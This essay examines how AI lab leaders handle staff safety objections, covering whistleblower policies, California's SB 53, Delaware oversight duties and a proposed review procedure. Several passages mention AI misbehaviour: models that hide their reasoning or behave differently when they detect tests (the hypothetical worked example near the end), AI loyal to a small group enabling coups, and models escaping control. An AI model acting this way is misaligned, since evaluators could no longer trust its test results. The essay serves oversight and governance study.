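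The best test is to follow one leader as their control changes. Asselmann, Holst and Specht (2023) found in *Longitudinal bidirectional associations between personality and becoming a leader* that leaders' personalities already differed from other people's years before they took charge. A new role can also improve people. Leeds University Business School's *Can becoming a leader change your personality?* describes two studies that linked promotion to greater conscientiousness.

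Few lab heads can be compared before and after a change in their power. Musk and Zuckerberg have controlled their companies throughout, so a change in how either man answers his staff needs another explanation. Hassabis and his co-founders gave up final control of DeepMind when they sold it to Google in 2014. Amodei worked under others at OpenAI before he ran Anthropic. Colleagues who worked with Hassabis or Amodei in both periods could say whether he took objections differently, but growing stakes and competition could also explain a difference.

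Researchers can compare responses to cheap and costly requests even when control of a lab hasn't changed. If only cost matters, leaders might grant 80 percent of cheap requests and 20 percent of costly ones, however much power they have. If only power matters, powerful leaders might grant 40 percent of both kinds and other leaders 60 percent. The effect of power would therefore appear as a difference in how often more and less powerful leaders grant requests that cost about the same. However, a leader who can resist investors may be more willing to grant a costly request that he agrees with.

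### How far competition could explain the refusals

A leader with perfect judgment might still refuse to slow down. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three labs that each decide how much computing to spend on making AI more capable. A catastrophe at any lab ruins all three, but a lab that gets ahead has better odds of winning a commercial prize. In the model, racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A rule binding all three labs would lengthen this to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent to about 4 percent. A lab that adopts the slower pace alone loses ground for a much smaller gain in safety, because its rivals slow down only part of the way.

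These figures describe an imagined scenario and are not forecasts. The model also cannot show that competition, rather than overconfidence, drives the race. Gan assumes that racing labs put half of their computing into research, then sets the strength of the contest to make that choice worthwhile. At that speed, another month of delay would cut the model's running total of danger by 8.3 points. Without a contest, a lab would accept the month in return for any cut above 0.75 points. Gan attributes the difference to the contest, but leaders who thought the danger was about an eleventh of its true size (0.75 / 8.3) would race just as fast without one.

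An experiment offers more direct evidence that competition affects people who have no power over anyone. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired volunteers in a game about developing AI. Each round, a player could develop safely and advance one step, or develop unsafely and advance one and a half. The unsafe choice also earned more immediately, but it raised the player's own risk of a setback at the end.

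The researchers predicted that a higher maximum risk would make people more careful and that cautious people would play more safely, but their planned tests supported neither prediction. They then looked for other patterns among 338 players and found that the odds of an unsafe choice were nearly twice as high if the opponent had just made one. Players who had fallen behind also tended to take more risks than players who were ahead. These later findings need repeating because the researchers looked for them after the planned tests had failed. The game also let a player's recklessness hurt only that player, whereas recklessness in AI development could hurt others.

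Evidence from real disputes points in a similar direction. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) examined 43 public disputes in which people made demands of companies or public bodies that used AI. Four ended within a year, including the dispute over the algorithm that graded British school leavers in 2020. In all four, the harm was immediate and easy to trace to a decision, and the institution had an easy alternative. Demands tended to fail when they threatened an institution's main interests and concerned harms that had not yet happened, even if a visible coalition supported them. Most safety objections at AI labs are demands of this kind.

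Two of the disputes were at Google, whose founders held a majority of the votes during both. Google let Project Maven lapse after its staff protested, but it kept Project Nimbus, a cloud contract with the Israeli government. Pi and colleagues report that the Nimbus contract prevents Google from withdrawing its services, so Google had far more to lose by giving in to staff over Nimbus than over Maven. They worked only from public cases, and they drew their list of influences from the same cases it is meant to explain. Their study therefore suggests that how much a company would lose by giving in affects its decision, but it doesn't measure the size of that effect.

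Even before anyone objects, the type of harm can also make leaders less inclined to act on safety concerns. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to their source. A chief executive who responds to these incentives will seem to ignore warnings about distant dangers, even if he weighs other advice well.

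### Scoring the disputes

In the table, "for" means the known facts fit an explanation, "against" means they are hard to reconcile with it, and "unclear" means outsiders lack the records needed to decide. The table has no column for the selection of confident people, because one dispute can't show whether a leader was already confident before he had power.

| Dispute | Power | Cost | Merits | Confidentiality |
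|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing for OpenAI's Superalignment team | Unclear | For | Against; Altman agreed that more was needed | Not relevant |
| Aschenbrenner's dismissal | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | For, but disputed |
| OpenAI's exit agreements | Unclear | For; the concession was cheap | Against; Altman apologised | Against; the ban covered criticism as well as secrets |
| OpenAI's three dismissals in 2026 | Unclear | Unclear | Against; OpenAI supported the recommendations | For, but disputed |
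| "Pacing the Frontier" | For; Zuckerberg dissented | For | For; he gave reasons | Not relevant |
| Military uses of AI | Against; Google's answer changed while control did not | For, except at Anthropic | Unclear | Not relevant |
| Coxon's call to stop racing | Unclear | For | For | Not relevant |
| Google's 2020 paper on language models | Unclear | Unclear | For, but disputed | For in Mitchell's case, but disputed |
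| Meta's filters and chatbots | For | For | For; Zuckerberg saw no data on harm from the filters | Not relevant |
| Limits on Grok | For | For | Unclear | Not relevant |

The cost explanation fits seven of the ten disputes. The power explanation fits three, but cost also fits those three, so no dispute fits power alone. Both explanations may be true of Musk or Zuckerberg, but their cases are only weak evidence that power mattered.

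It is too easy, however, to explain a refusal by the burden of the request, because almost any request can be called burdensome after it has been refused. A fairer test would have someone estimate the burden of each request before the leader answers it. By that test, the White House accord of September 2026 would have counted as a light burden. It commits its signatories to safety controls and audits, but Gan notes that it has no penalties and sets no limit on speed. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and xAI all signed it. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) reports that Musk, Altman and Hassabis also voiced support that month for Amodei's call to pace AI development. Neither the accord nor Amodei's call was a request from staff, but the responses to both suggest that concentrated control doesn't stop leaders from agreeing to something that requires little of them.

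Confidentiality can explain only what happened to the objectors, not how leaders answered their objections.

### What a run of refusals can show

Even if ten disputes all ended in refusal, how strongly they count as evidence against a powerful leader depends on how the observer heard about them.

Suppose powerful leaders reject 70 percent of objections and other leaders reject 60 percent. A powerful leader's rejection of an objection then has a 70 percent chance if power has this effect and a 60 percent chance if it has none, so it favours the power explanation by 7 to 6. Ten independent rejections favour it by (7/6)¹⁰, or about 4.7 to 1, and an observer who started with even odds should end up about 82 percent sure of the power explanation.

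Now suppose that only rejections become public. Every public case would then be a rejection whether or not power matters, so the ten cases favour neither explanation, even taken together.

The truth probably lies between these extremes. If every rejection and one in ten acceptances became public, about 96 percent of public cases would be rejections under the power explanation, compared with 94 percent without it. Ten public cases that were all rejections would then be only 1.25 times as likely under the power explanation as without it.

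The objections also need to be independent. If ten researchers object to the same launch and receive the same answer, that is closer to one case than to ten. An acceptance counts for more than a rejection. Its probability is 30 percent if power has this effect and 40 percent if it doesn't, so one acceptance cancels nearly two rejections. If a complete log showed that a powerful leader had rejected 70 of 100 independent objections, it would favour the power explanation by about 9 to 1, which is stronger evidence than any collection of scandals could provide but still leaves room for doubt.

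### Staff leverage as a counterweight

A founder who can't be outvoted still needs people to build his models. In Brookings' *Researchers United?*, a commentary from early 2025, a venture capitalist recalls being told that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to make a state-of-the-art model. That number has since grown, but high pay suggests such people are still scarce. Meta reportedly offered one researcher $250 million over four years, according to *Why Sky-High Pay for AI Researchers Is Bad for the Future* (2026). A leader who ignores such a researcher's safety objections may lose her, so he has a reason to listen even if he disagrees.

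Scarce skills help workers most when they act together. *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* (2025) cites the researcher Haydn Belfield, who credits the success of activism among AI workers to their shared culture as well as their bargaining power. The OpenAI staff's threat of mass resignation in 2023 was strong because nearly all of them signed it and they had other jobs to go to. The same threat from thirty safety researchers would have put much less pressure on the company. The staff also used their leverage to bring back a chief executive whom the directors distrusted, so such leverage can override a safety concern as easily as support one.

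Equity can keep employees from leaving until it vests, and an employee with a large stake may not want to delay a profitable launch. Once she can sell her shares, she can afford to quit. Companies can also offer more money to people who threaten to leave. According to Lovely's *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak*, when DeepMind's founders tried to break away from Google in 2017, Google raised pay and stock awards for them and their staff, and they stayed.

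Rival employers make an objector's threat to leave believable. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) reports that Google lost two prominent researchers in one month, Noam Shazeer to OpenAI and the Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic. But if every lab is in the same race, an objector who moves to a rival hasn't stopped the launch she was worried about, and she may speed up another one.

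Staff appear to have changed some decisions in 2026. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that Brockman scrapped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had criticised. OpenAI also backed a transparency bill in Illinois and an auditing bill in California, and employees say they helped change its attitude to regulation. A company spokesperson attributed the change to what OpenAI was seeing in its own technology. Sources close to the companies said executives were adapting to a political backlash and wanted to shape rules they now expected anyway. Employees have a reason to overstate their influence and executives to understate it, so the truth may be somewhere in between.

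Leverage has worked less well against valuable contracts. Lovely reports that Google concluded its deal for classified military work, on terms that allow "any lawful use", despite the letters from its staff. In May 2026, DeepMind's employees in Britain voted to unionise. Some were considering "research strikes", in which they would put off work likely to improve Google's main products while continuing minor updates. Such a strike would give Google more to lose by refusing than a letter does, since a letter can hurt the company only through bad publicity.

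### Whether automation weakens that leverage

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that people who seize power have always needed many others to cooperate. Soldiers can refuse to fire, and officials can refuse to carry out orders. If AI systems could do these jobs, a small group might no longer need anyone else's consent, especially if the systems were loyal only to that group. The paper mainly concerns the seizure of whole countries, including by the head of an AI company. Ignoring a safety objection takes far less cooperation, but the same reasoning applies, because a researcher can't put much pressure on her employer by withholding work that a machine can do.

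Lovely applies this to the labs and expects researchers to lose their leverage once AI can fully automate AI research. *AI Safety Has 12 Months Left*, a 2026 blog post, predicts that safety researchers could stop being scarce within 12 to 18 months. Axios found that some researchers share this worry and believe the time in which their skills command a premium is running short.

Staff leverage has evidently survived the automation of most coding. In June 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the company's internal code, as Axios reported. In September, OpenAI said it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Yet in October, Curi described researchers challenging executives and shaping policy.

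The reason may be that AI has so far made researchers more productive without making them unnecessary. Suppose a lab has 1,000 researchers and AI does 80 percent of the research. If AI can do its part without them and 100 people leave, the lab loses 10 percent of the human share, or 2 percent of its research. But if people still have to choose each project and check the results, the same departures hold up 10 percent of all the research, including AI's part. If the lab has meanwhile shrunk to 200 researchers, losing 100 would hold up half. On these assumptions, researchers' leverage grows as automation advances, then collapses when AI no longer needs people to direct and check it. The Brookings commentary's prediction that researchers' power would keep growing with the technology would hold only until then.

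A small staff has weaknesses too. A company can pay 200 people enough to keep them content, or choose them for their loyalty, much more easily than it can 1,000.

Commenters on *AI Safety Has 12 Months Left* disagreed about whether safety researchers have any leverage to lose. One said they had none, and another called that "really, really false". The post suggests a position between the two, that labs care about safety partly to keep their best capabilities researchers, many of whom want labs to care about it. If so, safety staff depend on their capabilities colleagues' leverage, which will last until AI can replace those colleagues, whatever happens to safety research jobs.

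Automation could also prevent objections from being raised, so that leaders never have to reject them. Each person who works on a model might notice a danger or tell somebody outside the company, so a lab with fewer people has fewer chances of either. AI systems could look for problems instead, perhaps more thoroughly, but the leader would probably decide what they looked for and who read the results.

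If staff lost leverage, a leader would gain practical power without any change in voting power. That would provide some of the before-and-after evidence that is missing now. An investigator could compare teams inside one lab as AI takes over more of their work. If leaders listen mainly because they need their staff, they should start refusing more objections first from the teams that are easiest to replace, even when the requests cost no more than before. If leaders decide on cost or merit instead, equally strong objections that cost the same to address should fare equally well, whichever team raises them.

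## Choosing safeguards that keep objections heard

Employees who can no longer pressure a lab by threatening to leave will depend more on rules that require its leaders to hear them. Which rules a lab needs depends on where objections get dropped. Suppose a company's staff notice 100 problems and raise 50, managers pass on 20, and the chief executive acts on 15. If the chief executive acted on all 20, the company would deal with 5 more problems. If managers passed on 40 and the chief executive still acted on three-quarters of them, it would deal with 15 more.

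A safeguard achieves little if it targets the wrong step in handling an objection. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, describes a letter from twenty House Democrats that relied partly on reporting by the *New York Times*. Months before the attack on Hugging Face, two OpenAI employees warned executives that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. Executives reportedly replied that testing had to move fast for the models to ship on time. An anonymous hotline would not have helped these employees, because executives had already heard their warning. They needed someone with no responsibility for the schedule who could order better monitoring.

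### Getting people to speak

An anonymous channel helps employees who fear punishment. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) gives staff and contractors an "Integrity Line". The Compliance team runs it and can reply to people without learning who they are. Heavy use of such a hotline can be a good sign, as Stubben and Welch's records suggested.

Many AI employees seem not to trust these channels. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that advises people inside AI companies, interviewed current and former staff for *AI Companies*. A large share did not know about or understand their employer's reporting system. One former insider said managers automatically found out who had taken the training on how to report. AIWI campaigns for better policies and gives no figures, so the interviews show that distrust exists but not how common it is.

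Anonymity is also hard to protect in small teams. If only four people have seen a test result, a company that receives an anonymous report about it has a one-in-four chance of guessing the author without any other information. Giving more people access to test results would protect the author better than software can.

Publishing the policy lets employees and outsiders check who receives reports and what happens next. They would learn more if the lab also published how many safety concerns it received, how many changed a decision, and how many of the people who raised them left within a year. AIWI cites a study in which 54 percent of 70 Dutch companies published statistics on whistleblowing cases, and says no major AI company does.

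Limits on non-disparagement terms help former staff. A lab can reasonably forbid them to reveal how a model works, but it doesn't need to stop them from calling its launch reckless. Dropping the ban on criticism may not be enough if shares are hard to sell, because a private company can still pressure former staff by choosing who may take part in a share sale.

### Channels run by the person complained about

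A reporting channel fails if it leads back to the person whose conduct is in question, as when Elizabeth Holmes passed Tyler Shultz's email to Sunny Balwani. California's 2025 frontier AI law, SB 53, addresses part of this problem. Large developers must provide an anonymous reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and share reports and responses with officers and directors at least quarterly. They do not have to share a report with an officer or director accused in it, according to the text on FindLaw.

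The law doesn't specify who must run the channel. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research institute LawAI, warns that a company could assign it to its own lawyers, who owe their duty to the company, or to an executive who might be the subject of a report. Quarterly updates can also arrive too late. If a lab releases a model every two months, an objection filed just after one update could reach directors a month after the launch it was meant to stop.

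AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) found that OpenAI had at least partly addressed 8 of AIWI's 13 earlier recommendations. But the policy had no appeals process and no separate route for complaints about senior leaders, and it didn't make clear how independent the Compliance team was. One remedy is to send every report simultaneously to two people, neither of whom works for the other. At least one should answer to the outside directors, and the system should automatically exclude anyone the report names.

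### Making refusal harder

When an employee escalates a safety concern at OpenAI, Compliance and relevant experts check whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. They can then pass the concern to senior leaders or the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI's policy sets targets of two business days to acknowledge a report and 30 days to give an update, but lists them only for misconduct reports. For a safety concern, Compliance promises to say when its review has ended. So an employee could learn that the right people had made the decision, but not why they disagreed with her.

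A useful written answer to an objection would name the person who decided, the evidence that person examined, and the result that would change the decision. The evidence that requiring such answers improves decisions is indirect. In a 1999 review of research on accountability, Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded that people think more carefully if they know in advance that they must explain themselves to a well-informed audience whose views they don't know. People who learn this only after choosing tend to defend their choice. Chief executives should therefore know before they decide that they will have to write the answer. The practice fails if lawyers write the same reply to every objector.

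Recording estimates before a meeting keeps a powerful person from dictating everyone else's answers. The Delphi method does this by collecting anonymous estimates, showing the group a summary and letting people revise. In 1999, Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed studies comparing Delphi with ordinary discussion groups. Delphi groups were more accurate in five comparisons, less accurate in one and about equal in two. Few of these experiments resembled a decision about a dangerous product.

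It is harder to decide whether the leader should also record his estimate before seeing anyone else's. Doing so lets the board see later how far he moved, but it also gives him a position to defend. A sensible compromise is for staff and outside experts to record their estimates first, and for the leader to read them before forming his own. The board then loses a way to measure how much weight he gives to advice, but he may give that advice more weight.

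Boards should also judge leaders on how they made their decisions. If skipping a test raises a launch's risk of serious harm from 2 to 6 percent, the launch will still cause no serious harm 94 times in 100. A board that looks only at results will therefore usually reward the leader who skipped the test. Asking whether he ran it avoids this error. It also makes him answerable for the process, which may help. De Wit and colleagues found that managers used more advice when led to think of power as responsibility. But the leader may learn to produce good paperwork for a decision he has already made.

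### A safety committee that can say no

None of these measures stops a leader who answers an objection carefully and then launches anyway. A committee of outside directors can, if it has the authority to delay a release. If a busy or badly informed committee does nothing, a launch that needs its signature is held up, but a launch that it has to order delayed goes ahead.

The committee also needs its own staff and computing budget. After the space shuttle *Columbia* broke up in 2003, killing seven astronauts, investigators found that NASA's safety staff depended on the shuttle programme for money. They recommended an independent technical authority, paid from headquarters, with no responsibility for schedule or cost. This was their judgment about one disaster, and they did not test whether independent authorities prevent others. Still, a lab's safety staff are similarly dependent if the executive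 behind a launch allocates their computing.

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can delay releases, but OpenAI has not published a record of the objections the committee receives. At Meta and SpaceX, a committee could delay a launch only as long as Zuckerberg or Musk chose to keep its members. A rule requiring these companies to announce when they overrule or replace such a committee would at least make doing so more embarrassing.

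### What Delaware law asks of directors

Directors of companies incorporated in Delaware, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, have a legal duty of oversight, which a Delaware court set out in the 1996 *Caremark* case. They must try in good faith to set up a system that reports serious risks to the board, and they must not knowingly ignore its warnings.

In 2019 Delaware's Supreme Court let a shareholder sue the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people. According to the complaint, the board had no committee for food safety and no regular process for hearing about it. The ruling that let shareholders sue Boeing's directors followed the same reasoning. In 2023 a judge held in a case about McDonald's that executives share the directors' duty of oversight within their own areas and must report warning signs upward.

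The duty gives directors a reason to ask how safety objections reach them, but it will rarely determine how they respond. Shareholders who sue have to show bad faith, so directors who hear an objection, discuss it and approve the launch will almost always win. Delaware courts have been much more willing to hold directors responsible for ignoring illegal conduct than for misjudging a business risk. SB 53 makes that limit less important for AI, because a large developer that breaks its own published safety framework now breaks the law.

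Employees can't enforce the duty unless they are shareholders suing on the company's behalf. But a written objection that reaches the board makes it hard for directors to claim later that they didn't know. Company lawyers may discourage written objections for that reason. AIWI notes that OpenAI's policy doesn't rule out using legal privilege to keep discussions of a report secret.

SpaceX moved its incorporation to Texas in 2024, so the Delaware rulings do not bind the directors responsible for xAI.

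### How the labs compare

The table combines what was public about the labs' policies in January 2026 with what they had promised outside evaluators by November.

| Lab | Policy on raising concerns | Evaluators' access |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Published; covers safety concerns and misconduct | Pilots with four groups; OpenAI approves which employees may talk to Apollo |
| Anthropic | Published only for breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy | Continuing access promised; embedded evaluators at work |
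| Google DeepMind | Not published | No matching promise |
| Meta | Not published | No matching promise |
| xAI | Not published | No matching promise |

According to its *Voluntary commitments*, Anthropic has a forum for safety suggestions, an emergency system for harmful uses of its products, and an anonymous channel for reporting breaches of its scaling policy. AIWI notes that the anonymous channel seems to be open to research partners and evaluators as well as staff. But the channel's usefulness depends on what the scaling policy contains, and the policy no longer commits Anthropic to pausing unilaterally.

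xAI told the survey behind Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025) that it had a policy but kept it private. A private policy might be excellent, but a researcher deciding whether to join xAI can't find out.

Musk and Hassabis did not match the access that Amodei and Altman promised outside evaluators, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The White House accord calls for an independent committee to review outside auditors' findings, but it sets no penalties, so a company that dislikes an auditor's questions can limit its answers. Koch (2026) argues in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that under such a system a company "shares only what it wants and hides the rest". Koch also helps lead AIWI, so his article and AIWI's assessments are not independent of each other.

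ARI (2026) and other advocacy groups urged the Senate to make independent audits compulsory. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that a senior OpenAI executive supports a bill along these lines. In California, two laws signed in September set up systems to certify independent AI evaluators and register AI auditors. Certification would help with competence, but an evaluator who hopes to be invited back still has a reason to be lenient. SB 53 does not protect evaluation companies from retaliation, and a lab can retaliate simply by choosing a different evaluator next time.

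### Reviewing a dismissal before it happens

A dismissed employee loses access to the records that could support her account. An independent review before the dismissal would avoid this. If the company feared a leak, it could suspend her access at once but keep paying her during the review. US federal employees already have a similar protection. The Office of Special Counsel can seek a 45-day halt to a dismissal that looks like retaliation.

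The reviewer would need to find out whether a written rule existed, whether the employee knew of it, and what happened to colleagues who did the same thing. Constantin reports that OpenAI dismissed the three researchers after checking their personal phones and finding disappearing messages in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research. OpenAI's policy lists "using non-approved communication channels" as an example of misconduct. A reviewer could ask whether OpenAI had approved Signal for this work, and how many other employees used it without losing their jobs. The reviewer should also put every allegation to the employee.

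An employee who expects to lose her job for poor work might file a safety objection to gain protection. The review limits the damage because the reviewer decides only whether the company would have dismissed her anyway, and well-documented poor work would settle that in days. It would be worse if the reviewer depended on management for future business or if the findings stayed secret. The reviewer should therefore report to the outside directors and publish at least a conclusion.

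### Who SB 53 protects

SB 53 applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and puts extra duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. It protects people in two ways, depending on what they report.

Any employee can report a violation of the law, including a false statement about catastrophic risk or a failure to follow the company's safety framework. For dangers that break no law, the law protects only "covered employees", the staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility. LawAI thinks most staff whose work relates to safety are probably covered, but courts may have to decide. A researcher like Jacob Coxon, who worked on pretraining, could not be sure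 of being covered. Contractors are generally not covered.

The danger must also involve a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. It must arise because a model helps make a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes control. The Meta employees who warned about chatbots and children would probably not have qualified, because harm to many children in separate conversations is not a single incident.

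A covered employee can report to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee who can investigate the problem. If she sues over retaliation, she must show that her report more likely than not contributed to it. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action without the report. A judge can block a dismissal while the case continues, but must first consider whether the dismissal would discourage her colleagues from speaking up.

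The state's own penalty for retaliation is weak, with a maximum fine of $10,000 per violation. A company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in that much about every eleven minutes. A lawsuit by the employee could cost the company much more. It is unclear what the Attorney General could do about a danger that breaks no law. His office has said it is hiring an AI expert, according to Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*.

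### Whether to protect disclosures to outside groups

After OpenAI's October dismissals, Charlie Bullock, a senior policy director at LawAI, pointed out that California protects people who report inside their company or to the government, but not those who go to private groups or the press. Nolan quotes him as adding that disclosures to outside safety organisations probably should not be protected.

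There is a good case for having employees take confidential safety concerns to government offices rather than private safety organisations. Any group can call itself a safety organisation, and an employee who trusted the wrong one could expose the design of a powerful model to a rival or a foreign government. Government offices can also require a company to hand over records, which private groups can't do.

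The case for extending the law to cover reports to private groups is that they have much of the expertise. An official who receives a report that a model hides its reasoning may need months to find someone who can check it, while METR or Apollo could start the same week. Some of their researchers already work inside the labs, but an engineer who raises a concern with them lacks the legal protection she would have if she wrote to a federal office with no AI staff.

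A narrow extension would meet most of Bullock's likely concerns. The law could protect disclosures to state-certified evaluators who have signed a confidentiality agreement with the lab, and only for information they need to assess the danger. The company would already have accepted the recipient. This would not help staff at a lab that lets no evaluators in, so it would work best alongside compulsory audits.

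### New York, Europe and Congress

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours. It is due to take effect in January 2027 and has no whistleblower section, so staff rely on the state's general whistleblower law. That law is broader than California's: it covers contractors and former employees, and it protects reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety even if only one person is at risk. An employee usually has to try to tell her employer before going to a public body. Once the RAISE Act takes effect, she will also be able to report a developer for hiding an incident from the state, because doing so will be a violation of law.

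The European Union's whistleblower directive protects contractors, job applicants and former staff, as well as current employees, who report breaches of EU law. Since August 2026 it has also covered breaches of the AI Act, which requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. Employees can report inside the company or to an authority, and the EU's AI Office has its own channel. The directive also protects some people who go public. OpenAI's policy explains to its European staff that this protection can apply if earlier reports led to no appropriate action in time, the public faces an imminent danger, or an authority could not be trusted to protect the person or the evidence. Transformer suggests that Americans might report to Europe if they have no expert office at home. They can, but a researcher who is fired in San Francisco may struggle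 to use European law to get her job back.

No federal law in the United States yet protects AI staff in this way. Republican Chuck Grassley and five senators from both parties introduced the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) in May 2025. It would protect reports of a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security, with no minimum number of deaths. According to LegisLetter's *S. 1792*, an employee who suffered retaliation could get her job back and double her lost pay. But the bill would protect only reports to her employer, the government or Congress, so it would not have covered disclosures to a private safety group either.

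The bill went to a Senate committee and was still there in June 2026, when Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, this time including contractors. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, call the amendment the proposal's best chance of a vote. Congress had not enacted the protections by early December, and any bill still pending when the current Congress ends in January 2027 will have to be reintroduced. According to The Information, AI companies including OpenAI and Anthropic have lobbied against bills that would protect whistleblowers, on the grounds that trade secrets could get out.

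### One objection from start to finish

Suppose a lab plans to release a model on 30 March 2027, and a researcher finds signs that the model behaves differently when it detects a test. The lab has a committee of three outside directors with their own staff and computing budget, and cannot release a model without the committee's consent.

| Date in 2027 | What happens | Who acts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 February | The lab publishes a limit: no release if the model hides its behaviour in more than 1 percent of realistic test runs | Chief executive, with the committee's consent |
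| 2 March | The researcher finds hidden behaviour in 9 of 200 runs and files a one-page objection | Researcher; her manager and the committee's staff both receive it |
| 3 March | The staff acknowledge it and take the head of safety off the review, because he approved the original tests | Committee's staff |
| 5 March | Two reviewers and an outside evaluator separately record their estimates | Reviewers and evaluator |
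| 8 March | The committee pays for 10,000 more runs | Committee chair |
| 19 March | The new runs find hidden behaviour 300 times | Outside evaluator |
| 22 March | The chief executive proposes to launch on time with an extra monitor, and gives his reasons in writing | Chief executive |
| 24 March | The researcher replies that nobody has tested the monitor | Researcher |
| 25 March | The committee withholds its consent | Three outside directors |
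| 20 April | After retraining, the model hides its behaviour in 40 of 10,000 runs | Outside evaluator |
| 27 April | The lab releases the model and sends the researcher a final written answer | Chief executive, with the committee's consent |
| 27 October | The staff compare her pay, duties and computing with those of similar colleagues | Committee's staff |

The researcher's first result, 4.5 percent, was already over the limit. But with only 200 runs, the true rate could easily have been anywhere from about 2 to 8 percent, and the chief executive could fairly say that her test conditions were unrealistic. The larger test used conditions both sides had accepted beforehand and put the rate between about 2.7 and 3.3 percent. This settled that the model was over the limit, so they could argue only about whether the monitor made up for it.

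The researcher may still object on 27 April. A rate of 0.4 percent could mean that retraining fixed the problem, or that the model became better at recognising tests. The final answer should include both possibilities and specify what would make the lab withdraw the model, such as the monitor finding hidden behaviour in more than 1 percent of a sample of real use. The whole procedure has delayed the launch by four weeks.

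If she had accused the chief executive of hiding test results, the staff would have kept the report from him and sent it to the committee's chair, who would have hired an outside investigator. If the committee had approved the launch on 25 March, she could have gone to the Attorney General. Her legal position would have been fairly strong because the lab's published framework included the 1 percent limit. Breaking that limit would have violated SB 53, so she would not have needed to be a covered employee or predict 50 deaths. She would have had much less protection if the limit had existed only in an internal memo.

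A lab that receives 200 objections a year can't put them all through the full procedure. The committee's staff could sort them within two days, reserve the full procedure for those where the harm would be severe or hard to reverse, and leave managers to answer the rest in writing. Each month the staff should also pick a few of the managers' cases at random and review them in full, since a serious warning can look minor to someone in a hurry to launch.
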